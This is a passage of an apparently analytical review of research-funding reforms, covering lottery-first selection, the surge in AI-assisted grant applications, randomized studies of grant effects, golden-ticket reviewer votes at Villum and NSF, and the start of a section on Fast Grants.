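Luebber and colleagues summarize the results as 10 percent more submissions and 23 percent more funded projects from women. These are relative increases in women's share of submissions and funded projects, not in their numbers. The number of funded women fell from about 89 to 81 and then 72 because the foundation made fewer awards.

Nobody randomly assigned applicants to the two procedures, so the study can't show that the lottery caused the change. The earlier procedure was also a race, which probably favored people with free time and administrative support, so ending it could have raised women's share without any lottery. The foundation also added a second academic reviewer in 2023. The evidence for the increase among winners is fairly weak, with 90 percent confidence intervals that run from less than one percentage point to about 17. The Volkswagen Foundation reports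 that women's participation also rose in the last rounds of "Experiment!", but that is another comparison over time.

#### Cost

The 68 percent saving comes from a simulation based on surveys. Applicants said they and their collaborators spent an average of 10.7 hours on the outline and 72 hours on a full proposal. Luebber and colleagues valued this time at €40 an hour, added the cost of reviewing and administration, and estimated that the 2024 round cost €4.19 million. They put the cost of an ordinary competition, in which applicants submit full proposals directly, at €13.13 million.

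More than 6,000 short outlines took about 65,000 hours to prepare, compared with 36,000 hours for 500 full proposals. Academics spent only about 1,900 hours reviewing those proposals.

The estimate for the ordinary competition is less certain because it depends on how many people would have written full proposals, which Luebber and colleagues took from applicants' answers to a survey question. The total implies about 4,000 proposals for 150 awards, and it seems doubtful that so many people would spend 72 hours on a chance of less than 4 percent. With 2,000 proposals the saving would be about a third, and with fewer than about 1,400 there would be none. At the same hours per proposal, the 600 proposals in the first-come, first-served round would have cost only about €1.8 million, not counting administration or the time of people who were still writing when the portal closed. The surveys also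 had low response rates, and the hours for full proposals come from only 81 people.

#### Quality

A lottery-first draw ignores quality, so it excludes most of the best ideas. Of the 150 best ideas among the 5,792 eligible applications in 2024, the draw would have included about 13 on average. If merit follows a bell curve and ρ is again its correlation with reviewers' scores, the winners' merit averages about 2.2ρ standard deviations above the mean when reviewers choose 150 of 4,000 proposals, but only about 1.2ρ when they choose 150 of a random 500. Luebber and colleagues suggest that funders could use the time saved to assign more reviewers to each proposal, but ρ would have to nearly double to close that gap.

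Reviewers said the full proposals were about as good as they had expected. Luebber and colleagues couldn't check this because the foundation did not allow them to read the proposals. Before they ran the study, they had also argued for putting the lottery first, based on a simulation described in Times Higher Education's *Research grant simulator says funding lotteries are best*.

Applicants were almost evenly split, with 49.6 percent preferring the lottery-first approach and 47.8 percent the conventional one. On workload, 84 percent preferred the lottery, but only 35 percent thought it fairer and 25 percent thought it would fund better projects. Applicants for research grants may feel differently, since they have more places to apply than those seeking money for teaching.

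### Applications written with AI

AI writing tools reduce the work of applying even if the funder's rules stay the same. In Future Campus' *Research Grant System Teeters on the Cusp of an AI Hellscape* (2026), an Australian researcher describes producing a nearly finished application to a national health research scheme in two hours, starting from the title and aim of an earlier failed proposal. The last row of the entry table shows what could happen if an application takes half a day: 2,000 people compete for ten awards, and reviewers spend three times as many days reading as the awards are worth.

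Applications to 12 funders in six countries grew by 17 percent from 2022 to 2024 and by 57 percent from 2022 to 2025, according to the Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*. The increase ranged from 14 percent for British Academy postdoctoral fellowships to 142 percent for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. James Wilsdon, the institute's director, says in Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose 'existential threat' to how grants are awarded* (2026) that early figures for 2026 suggest even faster growth.

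It is less clear how much of the growth is due to AI. Wilsdon and his co-author, Geraint Rees, think AI played a significant part but wrote that it is "not yet possible to pinpoint" the link, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). Scarcer money may be another cause, since researchers may apply more often when they are rejected more often. Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI* reports that applications to UK Research and Innovation, the UK's main public research funder, rose by more than 80 percent in seven years while the number of grants it funded halved.

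AI may also make proposals less useful for finding good ideas. In the contest model, ranking works because it is easier to write a strong proposal about a good idea, and this advantage shrinks if software can write a polished proposal about anything. Only 5 percent of Marie Skłodowska-Curie applications fell below the quality threshold in 2025, compared with 20 percent in 2018. A lottery with the same threshold would admit nearly everyone, making it almost a pure lottery.

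Evidence on whether AI helps applicants win grants is mixed. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) examines confidential proposals from two large US universities and finds that greater AI use was associated with a higher chance of success at NIH, but not detectably at NSF. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026), apparently covering the same research, reports that an analysis of 5,700 confidential submissions and 131,000 awards linked AI use to more generic ideas that often repeat earlier projects. If AI use does lead to more generic ideas, the extra applications are unlikely to include many speculative proposals.

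NIH now will not consider applications "substantially developed by AI" to be applicants' original ideas. Rees and Wilsdon consider such bans unenforceable and want funders to give more weight to researchers' records and less to their written proposals. Gross and Bergstrom also suggest rewarding completed work, since competing for that reward produces science instead of proposals, but they warn that this approach favors people who are already successful.

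When a lottery comes before review, reviewers read the same number of proposals even if AI multiplies the entries, as long as each person can enter only once. The foundation behind Freiraum already excludes identical or very similar outlines from the same group. But most of the time that Luebber and colleagues estimate a lottery would save is time spent writing full proposals, so a lottery saves less as AI does more of that work.

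## What random draws reveal about the effect of funding

A lottery can also help a funder find out what its grants achieve. In a fair draw, only chance separates the applicants who get the money from those who don't, so a difference between the groups that is too large for chance must come from the grant. Comparing winners and losers chosen by reviewers won't show this, because reviewers pick winners for their promise, and promising researchers tend to publish more with or without a particular grant.

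*The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists*, a 2014 study of Russian medical researchers, noted that there was no randomized evidence on whether grants raise productivity. It found no effect from the President's grants, while the largest effect it reported from other studies was about six extra articles per winner over four years, among physicists. The results may differ partly because the programs differ and partly because some studies adjusted better than others for advantages the winners already had.

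### Matching winners with similar losers

One way to allow for the head start is to compare each winner with a similar loser. *The Impact of Research Funding on Knowledge Creation and Dissemination* (2020), by Rachel Heyard and Hanna Hottenrott, does this for SNSF project grants from 2005 to 2019. They estimated each researcher's chance of winning from age, sex, field, type of institution, earlier publications and citations, and the average score of recent proposals. They then paired each funded researcher with an unfunded applicant from the same field and year who had a similar chance and a similar average score.

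The funded researchers published about one more article a year for the next three years. A separate regression model produced almost the same estimate, with a typical researcher publishing 4.6 articles a year without a grant and 5.6 with one, an increase of 21 percent. In the regression, the benefit was clear for researchers under 45 and small for those between 45 and 65.

Matching works only if no unmeasured factor affects both the chance of a grant and later output. Heyard and Hottenrott name health, family circumstances, administrative duties and industry money as possible factors of this kind. The scores capture what reviewers thought of the ideas, which such studies usually miss, but the match uses a four-year average. A researcher with one outstanding proposal and one poor one can have the same average as someone with two middling ones, but is more likely to have won a grant. Good matches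 were also scarce, since nearly half of the applications succeeded. About 10 percent of the researchers in the comparison group were each used as a match more than 160 times, so the estimate depends heavily on a few people's careers.

A similar method gave a different result in Britain. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* found no significant effect of the awards on publications or citations, but a large effect on winners' later research income.

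Losing applicants may also benefit from having applied. Researchers who studied another Swiss program report in *simply applying for a competitive grant is a win* (Social Science Space, 2018) that preparing a proposal raised applicants' output whether or not they won. Any comparison among applicants therefore measures the effect of the money, not any effect of applying.

### Comparing applicants on either side of the line

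Another method compares applicants just above the funding line with those just below it. It assumes that the two groups are alike apart from the money, and that nobody at the funder moves favored applicants across the line. Noise in review helps, because the comparison comes close to a random draw if the choice of reviewers largely decides who lands on which side. A narrower band around the line makes the groups more alike but leaves fewer people to compare.

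Bol and colleagues applied this method to early-career grants in the Netherlands. According to The Scientist's *Study: Winning an Early-Career Research Grant Begets More Funding*, winners were two and a half times as likely as narrow losers to win a mid-career grant later. IZA, a labor economics institute in Bonn, describes a similar comparison of applicants for the European Research Council's large grants. The comparison followed them for up to nine years and found no significant overall gain in productivity, although physics was an exception.

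These studies and the British one suggest that a grant helps its holder win more funding later, but it is much less clear whether it leads to more research. Later funding is weak evidence of better science, because reviewers may treat an earlier grant itself as a sign of merit.

### The Explorer Grant follow-up

New Zealand's Explorer Grants allowed a cleaner test because a draw allocates them among the proposals a panel finds fundable. In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024) followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. They report that winners published at 0.95 times the losers' rate (95 percent credible interval 0.67 to 1.39) and accumulated citations at 1.06 times the losers' rate (0.79 to 1.43).

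The point estimates are that winners published 5 percent less than losers and received 6 percent more citations. The interval for publications runs from a third less to 39 percent more, so it is very unlikely that the grants doubled or halved output, but the Swiss estimate of 21 percent more articles is within the range. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a one-in-ten chance that the true gain in publications is 20 percent or more. Philip Clarke, a co-author, called the results inconclusive and the study "an important proof-of-concept" in a summary by the Health Economics Research Centre (HERC) at Oxford.

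The New Zealand and Swiss results needn't agree. Explorer Grants are small and meant for early, unconventional ideas, which may take longer than 3.8 years to lead to publications.

The scheme has also held few real draws. Excluding 2016 and 2018, when nobody lost, only 67 applications entered a draw between 2013 and 2019, and 37 of them won. The odds changed from year to year, so a fair analysis has to compare winners with losers from the same round. The sample should keep growing because the council still makes these awards. University of Auckland's *HRC grants $1m plus to health researchers with innovative ideas* (2026) lists seven projects from this year's round.

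### How many applicants a draw needs

We can estimate how large a more useful study would have to be from the width of the interval for publications. On a logarithmic scale, a 95 percent interval spans 3.92 standard errors, so the standard error here is (ln 1.39 − ln 0.67)/3.92, or about 0.186. By the usual standards, a study should have at least an 80 percent chance of finding a real difference significant at the 5 percent level. For that, the true log ratio must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero.

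With 88 researchers, the smallest increase that meets this test is about 68 percent. If the grants raised publications by 20 percent, a study this size would have had only about a one-in-six chance of detecting it.

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of applicants. To detect a ratio of R, a study therefore needs roughly

N = 88 × (2.8 × 0.186 / ln R)²

applicants, winners and losers together. The table gives the results, along with the same calculation for citations, whose standard error was about 0.151.

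| True increase from funding | Applicants needed, publications | Applicants needed, citations |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,600 | 1,700 |
| 20% | 720 | 475 |
| 50% | 145 | 95 |

Explorer Grants had 67 applicants in seven rounds, and at that rate would take about 75 years to reach 720. The calculation assumes that other applicants' output varies as much as in New Zealand and that a similar share of them win. A study needs nearly three times as many people when one applicant in ten wins as when half do, because there are so few winners.

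Testing whether a draw picks better or worse projects than a panel is harder still, because the projects in both groups get money. Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2023), in *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?*, work through a hypothetical trial at a British health research funder. To have a 90 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations in benefit to patients, the trial would need 132 funded projects chosen by each method. If a fifth of proposals succeed, that means 1,320 applications. A funder with 180 suitable applications a year would take 7.3 years to make the awards and would not have results for patients until around year 17.

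Even that assumes a large difference between the panel and the draw. In the earlier example with money for half the pool, a panel whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with merit beats a draw by 0.4 standard deviations. If the correlation is 0.05, the difference is a tenth as large and the trial needs a hundred times as many funded projects, or about 26,000. A funder that suspects its panel can't rank good proposals would have great trouble proving it with such a trial.

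Experiments on the review process are much easier when the result is available at once. In a Dutch Research Council competition for €800,000 early-career awards, half of the panelists, chosen at random, saw applicants' CVs and full proposals, while the other half saw the CVs and a one-paragraph summary. Leaving out the proposals had no detectable effect on the rankings, according to the Research on Research Institute's *AFIRE Funders' Forum Event series (2024-2025)*, a program of talks. Because the experiment compared rankings and didn't follow the research itself, it can't show whether the rankings were any good.

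### What a draw can't measure

#### Money from elsewhere

Applicants who lose one draw can win a grant elsewhere or win the next draw. If a grant raises output by 20 percent but 30 percent of losers find equivalent money, the difference between winners and losers shrinks to about 14 percent. A study then needs about twice as many applicants to detect the difference, or nearly 1,500.

The diluted figure is the right one for a funder who wants to know what its own program adds. To estimate the effect of having the money, a researcher can divide the log ratio by the difference between the two groups' chances of being funded, which is 0.7 in this example. This correction assumes that winning affects output only through money, so it fails if, for example, losing discourages people or winning itself leads to other opportunities. Heyard and Hottenrott think their estimates are larger than other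 studies' partly because SNSF dominates Swiss research funding, so their comparison group had no other project grant.

#### Rare successes

Publication counts are an especially poor measure of breakthroughs, which programs for speculative work are meant to produce. If a grant doubled the chance of a breakthrough from 1 in 200 to 1 in 100, the average number of publications might hardly change. Detecting the difference in breakthroughs directly would take a study of about 9,300 applicants, half of them randomly chosen for funding. Researchers would also have to agree on what counts as a breakthrough and wait years for the results.

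Publication counts can also miss smaller benefits. The Research on Research Institute reports that in the Austrian 1000 Ideas program, failed experiments led to new methods, abandoned approaches led to collaborations, and null results changed later grant proposals. Most grantees said they had no difficulty publishing even when their projects changed direction, so publication counts have some value, but they don't distinguish papers about a dead end from papers about a discovery.

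#### Proposals outside the draw

A draw shows the effect of money only on the kinds of proposals that enter it. The Explorer Grant results don't cover the roughly four in five applications that the panel turned down. In "Experiment!", the jury's favorites were entered in the draw but already had their grants, so there were no unfunded favorites to compare them with. Tie-break lotteries cover the narrowest range of proposals. If lots decide 4.5 percent of applications, as they have in Swiss project funding, a funder would have to process about 16,000 applications to get 720 drawn ones, and would then know only what a grant does for proposals near the funding line. It would still have to guess whether the same grant does more for a brilliant proposal, or for one that divides the reviewers.

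### Larger draws and pooled data

The best prospect for a single large study is the British Academy's threshold lottery, which awards grants of £10,000 for up to two years in the humanities and social sciences. RoRI reports that more than 2,000 applications had entered the draws by February 2025, and that the academy was following the outcomes in an ongoing trial. Barnett and Clarke are working with the academy.

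Based on the New Zealand figures, 2,000 applicants would be plenty to detect a 20 percent difference and almost enough to detect a 10 percent one. Detecting a difference would probably be harder in practice. In the Swiss data, researchers in the humanities and social sciences published about 1.5 articles a year, against 6.5 in the life sciences, and smaller counts make comparisons noisier. Some of the 2,000 applications may be repeat attempts by the same people. A £10,000 grant may also have an effect well below 10 percent, though it might be useful to learn that the effect is too small to matter.

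The academy's draw also changed who applies. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in the conference paper *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change…*, compared the small grants with two of the academy's fellowship schemes before and after the switch. They found about 500 additional applicants a year, with a disproportionate rise among Asian and British Asian researchers. This is better evidence than the Austrian, German or New Zealand counts that a lottery can attract more proposals. Because the applicants changed, comparing grantees from before and after the switch would confuse the effect of the draw with the change in applicants. Comparing winners and losers within a round avoids this problem.

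Smaller funders would have to combine their results. Times Higher Education's *International study to examine lottery-based research funding* (2020) reported RoRI's plan for what was then the largest analysis of randomization in grant funding. The resulting handbook describes experiments at the Volkswagen Foundation, SNSF, FWF and New Zealand's Health Research Council. RoRI's AFIRE program runs from 2024 to the end of 2027, with partners including the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation and Luxembourg's National Research Fund. According to RoRI's *AFIRE* page, it is drawing up a core set of outcomes for experiments with partial lotteries. If every funder measured the same outcomes over the same period, researchers could estimate the effect within each draw and then average the estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

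The largest pooled study so far, by Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025), covers ordinary competitions rather than lotteries, in 14 programs run by six funders in Europe and North America. Science|Business reports that the study includes more than 100,000 applications, and that 26 percent of applicants who won early-career funding also won funding later, compared with 15 percent of those who lost. These raw shares include the advantage winners already had before the award. Traag and colleagues also examined the earlier finding that losers who reapply later have more citation impact than winners. That pattern could arise simply because stronger losers are more likely to reapply, and a random draw wouldn't remove the problem if researchers again looked only at those who reapplied.

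Nobody appears to have published a comparable pool of lottery results. The data for one are easy to lose because funders track the people they fund better than the people they reject. The first "Experiment!" draw left 56 fundable proposals without a grant, enough for a comparison group nearly twice the size of the one from seven years of Explorer Grants. But the study that the Volkswagen Foundation commissioned surveyed only the grantees.

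## Golden tickets: one reviewer advances a proposal the panel would reject

A golden ticket gives extra weight to one reviewer's opinion, whereas a lottery limits how much reviewers' opinions count near the funding line. Each reviewer usually gets one ticket per round. Depending on the funder's rules, the ticket either guarantees the proposal a grant or gives it priority when the funder makes its final choice.

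An NSF program officer can already recommend a proposal that the panel ranked low, but the officer works for the agency, sees all the reviews, has no fixed number of exceptions and needs a division director's approval. A ticket holder is an outside expert who may have read only a fraction of the proposals and doesn't need a superior's approval. At NSF today, a reviewer who loves a proposal that the others dislike depends on the officer to recommend it.

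### The Villum Experiment

The main working example is the Villum Experiment, which the Villum Foundation, a private Danish foundation, started in 2017 to fund unorthodox ideas in the technical and natural sciences. Grants are up to DKK 2 million (about US$300,000) over at most two years. The foundation thinks consensus panels may miss some breakthrough ideas because those ideas look "unripe, too risky and even naive at first glance."

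Applicants to Villum Fonden's *Villum Experiment* program submit an anonymous proposal and budget, with their CV and a letter from their institution in separate files. The reviewers are 21 scientists with no connection to Danish research. Three of them read each proposal, without meeting or discussing it. They rate its originality, its potential impact and whether it is unlikely to suit an ordinary grant program, then give it an overall score. On the same review sheet, which the foundation has published, each reviewer may cast a "decisive vote" (the foundation's name for a golden ticket) for one application. Reviewers who cast one must explain their choice in writing.

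The foundation then ranks the proposals by score, taking the tickets into account. Foundation staff and a scientific working group check the CVs of the highest-ranked applicants for the right expertise. About 50 proposals go to the board, which makes the final decision.

The foundation added a lottery in 2025 because it was receiving too many applications. It randomly selected 350 of 1,207 short expressions of interest and invited those researchers to apply. Reviewers could use a golden ticket only on the resulting proposals, so the other 71 percent of ideas had no chance of getting one.

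#### Does a ticket guarantee a grant?

Accounts differ on what the ticket does. Wang writes that a reviewer may guarantee funding for one proposal, and Aarhus University's *A study of the influence of blind peer review* describes support "regardless of scores by other reviewers." The Villum Foundation promises less. After the first two years, it explained in *The significance of an anonymous application* that the board "must make strong arguments to reject" an idea a reviewer had flagged. In its 2025 chart, *Villum Experiment selection process*, the foundation "strives to grant all applications" with decisive votes.

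A ticket therefore creates a strong presumption of funding but doesn't guarantee it, because the proposal could still fail the CV check or the board could reject it. According to the foundation's 2025 call, every applicant the panel had put forward in earlier rounds passed the CV check. The foundation's descriptions of the program include no case in which the board rejected a proposal with a ticket.

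Madsen, Mongeon and Schneider (2025), in *Gender Disparity in Funding Rates in Double-Blind Grant Peer Review*, say that the ranking of combined scores alone determines which proposals the program funds. This can't be strictly true if tickets affect the ranking, as the foundation says they do.

#### How many decisions the tickets change

Recio-Saucedo, Crane and colleagues (2022) report in *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* that 31 percent of the grants in one round came through tickets. That would be 12 of the 39 grants if they mean the first round. But the reviewers used their tickets without knowing the other scores, so some of those proposals would probably have been funded without them.

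Suppose 21 reviewers each read about 50 of 350 proposals, so that each proposal gets three reviews, and each reviewer gives a golden ticket to the proposal they score highest. Suppose also that scores follow a bell curve and that the intraclass correlation is 0.3, about the lowest that Swiss panels showed for middling fellowship proposals. If there is money for 50 grants, about three in four of the proposals with tickets would have won anyway on their average score, so the tickets would change only about five decisions.

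The true number could be higher if reviewers save their tickets for proposals they expect others to dislike. But they cannot find out which proposals those are, and they are told to use the ticket for an application that is "truly extraordinary," not one that is likely to be rejected.

#### What grantees say

The foundation paid Aarhus University to study whether the program promotes original research. One resulting paper, *Risk-taking and research funding* (2026), by Bloch, Utoft, Stage and Wooding, uses surveys and interviews to examine how grantees perceive risk. Aarhus University describes a related study in which researchers interviewed 24 grantees to find out whether the grant's conditions gave them room for risky, novel work. Two of the researchers, Stage and Utoft, think such grants might lead to better results and more job satisfaction, according to Science|Business.

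Grantees can report whether a program made them feel free to take risks, which is useful to a funder who thinks scientists censor themselves, but they can't judge whether the proposals that reviewers backed with tickets turned out better than the ones that would have replaced them. Wang concludes that the published evidence leaves this question open. The program also combines tickets with anonymity, short applications and independent scoring, so even a clear difference between its grantees and other researchers would not show what the tickets contributed. Recio-Saucedo and colleagues report that when NSF tried anonymous applications, it funded proposals it would otherwise have rejected, and they mention no ticket in that pilot.

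### NSF's plans

NSF has discussed golden tickets for nearly four years. In early 2023 Erwin Gianchandani, the head of its new technology directorate, told Science|Business that the agency was "definitely thinking about it seriously," but gave no timetable. He acknowledged that consensus panels sometimes produce "a certain regression to the mean," and wanted to let a reviewer advance a proposal even if the rest of the panel was less excited. He planned to start with research close to the market, because in fundamental science it could take 15 to 20 years to tell whether a ticket had picked a better project. He also recognized that reviewers might use their tickets on proposals that would win anyway.

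NSF also partnered with the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, to design experiments on how the agency funds research. NSF was acting on a mandate in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, according to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*.

According to Feliciani's *Wildcard in the review panel* (2026), there were still no public reports on the ticket plan's progress by October 2025. The National Science Foundation's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress*, from April 2026, described a new Metascience Unit that would "trial the use of Golden Tickets" alongside fast grants. In September Brian Stone, who is performing the duties of NSF director, wrote in *NSF leadership in a new golden age of science* that a new Office of Metascience would assess the agency's new initiatives, expand those that work and end those that don't. His public message promised a series of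 announcements over the following weeks and months but did not mention tickets.

As of early October 2026, there is no public sign that any NSF reviewer has used a golden ticket. When the agency changed its review process in December 2025, it gave more discretion to program officers, not to reviewers.

### What a lone supporter would have to know

The case for golden tickets depends on a lone supporter knowing something that is lost in the panel's average score. If so, when two proposals have the same mean score, the one with a single enthusiastic backer should turn out better on average. Reviewer disagreement and the occasional success of rejected work are often cited in support of golden tickets, but neither is enough to justify them. Disagreement may be noise, and the success of rejected work may have been impossible to foresee.

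If reviewers' errors are independent and equally large, and both errors and merit follow bell curves, the panel mean contains all the information the scores give about merit. A mean of 3 then implies the same expected merit whether it comes from five 3s or from a 5 and four 2.5s, and every golden ticket that changes a decision funds a proposal with lower expected merit than the one it displaces.

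The claim can be true if some reviewers know more than others. Suppose a proposal scores 5, 2, 2, 2 and 2, where 5 is best, for a mean of 2.6. If the supporter is an expert whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, compared with 1.5 for the others, the best estimate weights each score by the inverse of its error variance. The expert's score then counts nine times as much as each of the others, and the estimate rises to 4.1. If the expert is instead one of the four skeptics, the estimate falls to 2.2. So a funder would need the reviewers who use their tickets to be the ones who understand the proposal best more often than not.

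Even when a proposal's supporter is an expert, four independent reviewers are unlikely to all score it two points too low by chance. They are more likely to do so if they share a mistake, such as distrust of an unfamiliar method. The case for a golden ticket is therefore strongest when panels are too cautious, as critics complain, and the skeptics are all wrong for the same reason.

The Villum Foundation asks reviewers how confident they feel about each assessment, but uses the answer only to break ties. Giving more weight to confident reviewers' scores would be another way to use differences in reviewers' knowledge, without letting any one person override the rest. This would work only if confident reviewers are more accurate.

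### A test on rejected conference papers

Lone support is common enough for a golden ticket to matter. In one Swiss funding call, 53 of 239 unfunded proposals (22 percent) had at least one reviewer whose vote was above the funding line, according to Wang. But the Swiss data don't show what became of those proposals. Wang tested whether lone support predicts anything using data from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference that publishes the scores of both accepted and rejected papers. Most papers get three to five reviews, each with a numerical score.

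Wang took 10,625 papers that the conference had rejected between 2017 and 2024, leaving out 2020, when it used an unusual scoring scale. He then asked which of them a funder should rescue if it had a few extra places, set at a fixed share of the papers accepted that year, from 1 to 10 percent. He chose papers by several rules and compared their citation percentiles two years later with those of a random draw from the same rejected papers. A paper's citation percentile is its position among submissions from the same year when ranked by citations.

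Lone support was the gap between a paper's highest and second-highest scores, adjusted for its panel mean and number of reviewers. The table shows the results when the number of extra places equals 10 percent of acceptances.

| Rule for choosing among rejected papers | Gain over a lottery, in percentile points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Best panel means | 6.63 | 4.11 to 8.66 |
| Highest single scores | 5.61 | 3.59 to 8.47 |
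| Widest spread of scores | 1.91 | −0.26 to 4.29 |
| Strongest lone support | −1.12 | −3.58 to 1.02 |

Choosing the submissions with the next-highest average panel scores beat choosing those with a single reviewer's support by 7.75 percentile points (95 percent interval 4.35 to 11.09). Relying on a single reviewer's support did about as well as a lottery. Wang calls these two methods equivalent because the 90 percent interval for the difference lies within five points of zero. He set that margin after seeing preliminary results, and the interval did not fall within it when the extra places were only 5 percent of acceptances.

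The 7.75 points probably exaggerate how badly real tickets would do. Wang's adjustment removes the effect of the panel mean, so his rule often picks papers that one reviewer liked and the others rated poorly. A real reviewer would more likely give a ticket to the proposal they liked best, and many of those proposals also have high averages. The rule that picks the highest single scores is closer to this and came within about a point of the panel mean. But its advantage over a lottery disappeared when Wang adjusted it for the mean too. One reviewer's enthusiasm was useful mainly because papers with one high score tend to have other good scores.

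In the most direct test of the premise, Wang matched rejected papers that had at least one score good enough for acceptance with papers from the same year that had the same number of reviewers and the same mean score, but none that high. Among the 698 pairs with citation data for both papers, the papers with a supporter ranked 0.17 percentile points higher, with an interval from −2.60 to 2.76. If a lone supporter knows something extra, that knowledge corresponded to a difference of less than about three points on average here.

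Papers with a wide spread of scores did better than papers with lone support, by 3.02 points (0.51 to 5.98). The spread also counts papers that one reviewer disliked and the others favored, so a lone detractor may be wrong more often than a lone supporter is right. Wang did not test this explanation, and the spread rule did not clearly beat the lottery. An earlier study of the same conference by Xie and colleagues found that papers with more inconsistent reviews got more citations, even among rejected papers. That fits Wang's results for spread but doesn't support golden tickets, which only let a reviewer advance a proposal the others would reject.

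#### Limits of the test

Nobody in this test used a ticket. Wang inferred support from scores, but a reviewer with only one ticket might draw on knowledge that a score doesn't capture. The conference also gives reviewers a new alias for each paper, so Wang couldn't tell which reviews came from the same person and couldn't simulate a limit of one ticket per reviewer.

He found citation records for only 69.8 percent of the rejected papers. Under three assumptions about the missing ones, panel means still beat the lottery by 5.05 to 9.88 points, while lone support did 0.69 to 1.52 points worse than the lottery. Without any assumption, the missing papers could change the conclusion, because the data can't rule out that lone supporters were right about them.

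Average citation percentiles are also a poor measure of rare successes, which are the main reason for having tickets. If lone support doubled the share of chosen papers in the top 1 percent by citations, from 1 percent to 2 percent, the average percentile would rise by only about half a point, far too little to detect when the interval is more than four points wide. A paper that founds a new field also scores barely higher than one that just makes the top 1 percent.

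A conference paper reports finished work, while a proposal describes work that may fail. Reviewers must guess more about a proposal, so special knowledge could matter more, but their guesses are probably also noisier, which is a reason to average them. Wang's results are the best available evidence on the premise behind golden tickets, and they count against it, but a test with real grants could still come out differently.

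### Evidence from real awards

The closest thing to a golden ticket with known results is at the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), which funds early energy technology for the US Department of Energy. Its program directors decide what to fund instead of following a panel's ranking. Goldstein and Kearney found in 2024 that the directors favor proposals that reviewers disagree on or call creative. According to Wang, these choices did not significantly reduce short-term project performance.

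This shows that a funder can support disputed proposals without obviously hurting its results. It doesn't show a benefit, and short-term performance is a poor measure of long shots. Goldstein and Kearney also didn't compare the directors' choices with what the same money would have produced if it had gone to proposals picked by lottery or to those with the next-best scores. Program directors have read all the reviews and are responsible for the whole program, so their results are better evidence for giving them more discretion than for giving each reviewer a ticket.

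An agency could instead fund further down the ranking, as NIH's heart institute did with its 2009 stimulus money. The extra grants had about the same citation impact per dollar as those above the usual cutoff, even though they were smaller and shorter. A ticket program has to do better than this option, because an agency with money for 20 more awards could give them to the next 20 proposals in the ranking with no extra work for reviewers.

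Wang also points to a 2011 study by Azoulay and colleagues, which he considers the clearest evidence that a funding rule can raise the rate of exceptional work. The scheme they studied allowed for failure over a long period and did not change how reviewers scored proposals. A funder that wants breakthroughs may gain more from longer grants with renewal rules that allow for failure than from golden tickets.

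Villum could supply better evidence, because it has records of real tickets since 2017. But Feliciani warns that collecting enough cases may take many years, because few proposals win only thanks to a ticket. If five decisions a round depend on a ticket, as in the calculation above, it would take 20 rounds to reach 100 grants. To compare these grants fairly, the foundation could pair each proposal that has a ticket but misses the funding line with the next-best proposal by score, toss a coin to decide which one gets the grant, and follow both projects. This would halve the tickets' effect on awards, which reviewers might resent.

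### Favoritism, herding and conflicts of interest

A golden ticket makes favoritism easier because a reviewer can advance a proposal without the others' agreement. Limiting each reviewer to one ticket restricts this less than it might seem. At Villum, 21 reviewers evaluate proposals for about 50 grants, so if they all used their tickets on different proposals and the board honored every one, tickets would decide about 42 percent of the awards. A funder worried about this could give tickets to only some reviewers, randomly chosen, or cap the share of the budget awarded through tickets.

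Feliciani suggests requiring reviewers to explain why they think the panel will reject a proposal and why the funder should support it anyway. Villum's form asks for a comment but lets the reviewer decide what to write. A written explanation makes obvious favoritism harder to defend, but an expert can usually find respectable reasons for backing a friend's project.

Anonymity and foreign reviewers protect better against personal ties than against favoritism toward a school of thought, because a reviewer can recognize a proposal's approach without knowing who wrote it. Villum also asks reviewers to report whether they could identify the applicant or institution, so it can spot leaks. Madsen and colleagues studied 2,041 applications to the program from 2017 to 2021 and still found a small gap in success rates between men and women, mostly in the life sciences. They attribute it to differences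 in field and experience between the two groups, not to the reviewers, who couldn't see names.

These safeguards would be harder to use at NSF, where reviewers normally see who is applying and most work in the same national research system as the applicants. Excluding everyone with a connection to the applicant would also exclude many of the people who know the subject best. Li found that NIH reviewers close to a subject were both better informed and more biased, which suggests that the reviewer whose expertise makes a ticket useful is often also the one most likely to use it unfairly.

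Herding, where reviewers move toward the opinion of the group, depends on when they cast their tickets. Feliciani distinguishes tickets cast before reviewers know the others' views, as at Villum, from tickets cast during or after a panel discussion. Casting tickets early protects independent judgment but wastes some on proposals that would have won anyway. Reviewers who wait can aim at proposals that are about to lose, but they may back down after hearing colleagues criticize their favorite, or not want to stake their reputation on it in front of them. Panelists who meet could also trade support, with one using a ticket on another's favorite in return for a better score elsewhere.

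A funder could avoid both herding and wasted tickets by asking each reviewer to rank a few proposals before anyone sees the other scores, then applying the ticket to the reviewer's highest-ranked proposal that missed the funding line. With 21 reviewers, this could change about 20 decisions instead of five. But this helps only if lone supporters know something that is lost when scores are averaged. If Wang's results carry over to grants, the funder would be replacing four times as many proposals with worse ones.

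## Fast Grants: small awards decided in days

Fast Grants, a private program for Covid-19 research, aimed mainly for speed. Its founders wanted scientists to finish the application in under 30 minutes, hear back within 48 hours and have the money a few days later. Much like a golden ticket, the program also funded proposals that only one or two reviewers strongly supported.

George Mason University economist Tyler Cowen, Berkeley bioengineer Patrick Hsu and Patrick Collison, chief executive of the payments company Stripe, started Fast Grants in April 2020. At the time, leading coronavirus researchers were still waiting to hear whether they could spend their existing grants on the new virus. The founders launched the program about ten days after having the idea, according to their own account, *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants* (2021), published by the venture capital firm a16z. They ran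 it through George Mason's Mercatus Center, which already made quick grants in other fields.

### How the program chose

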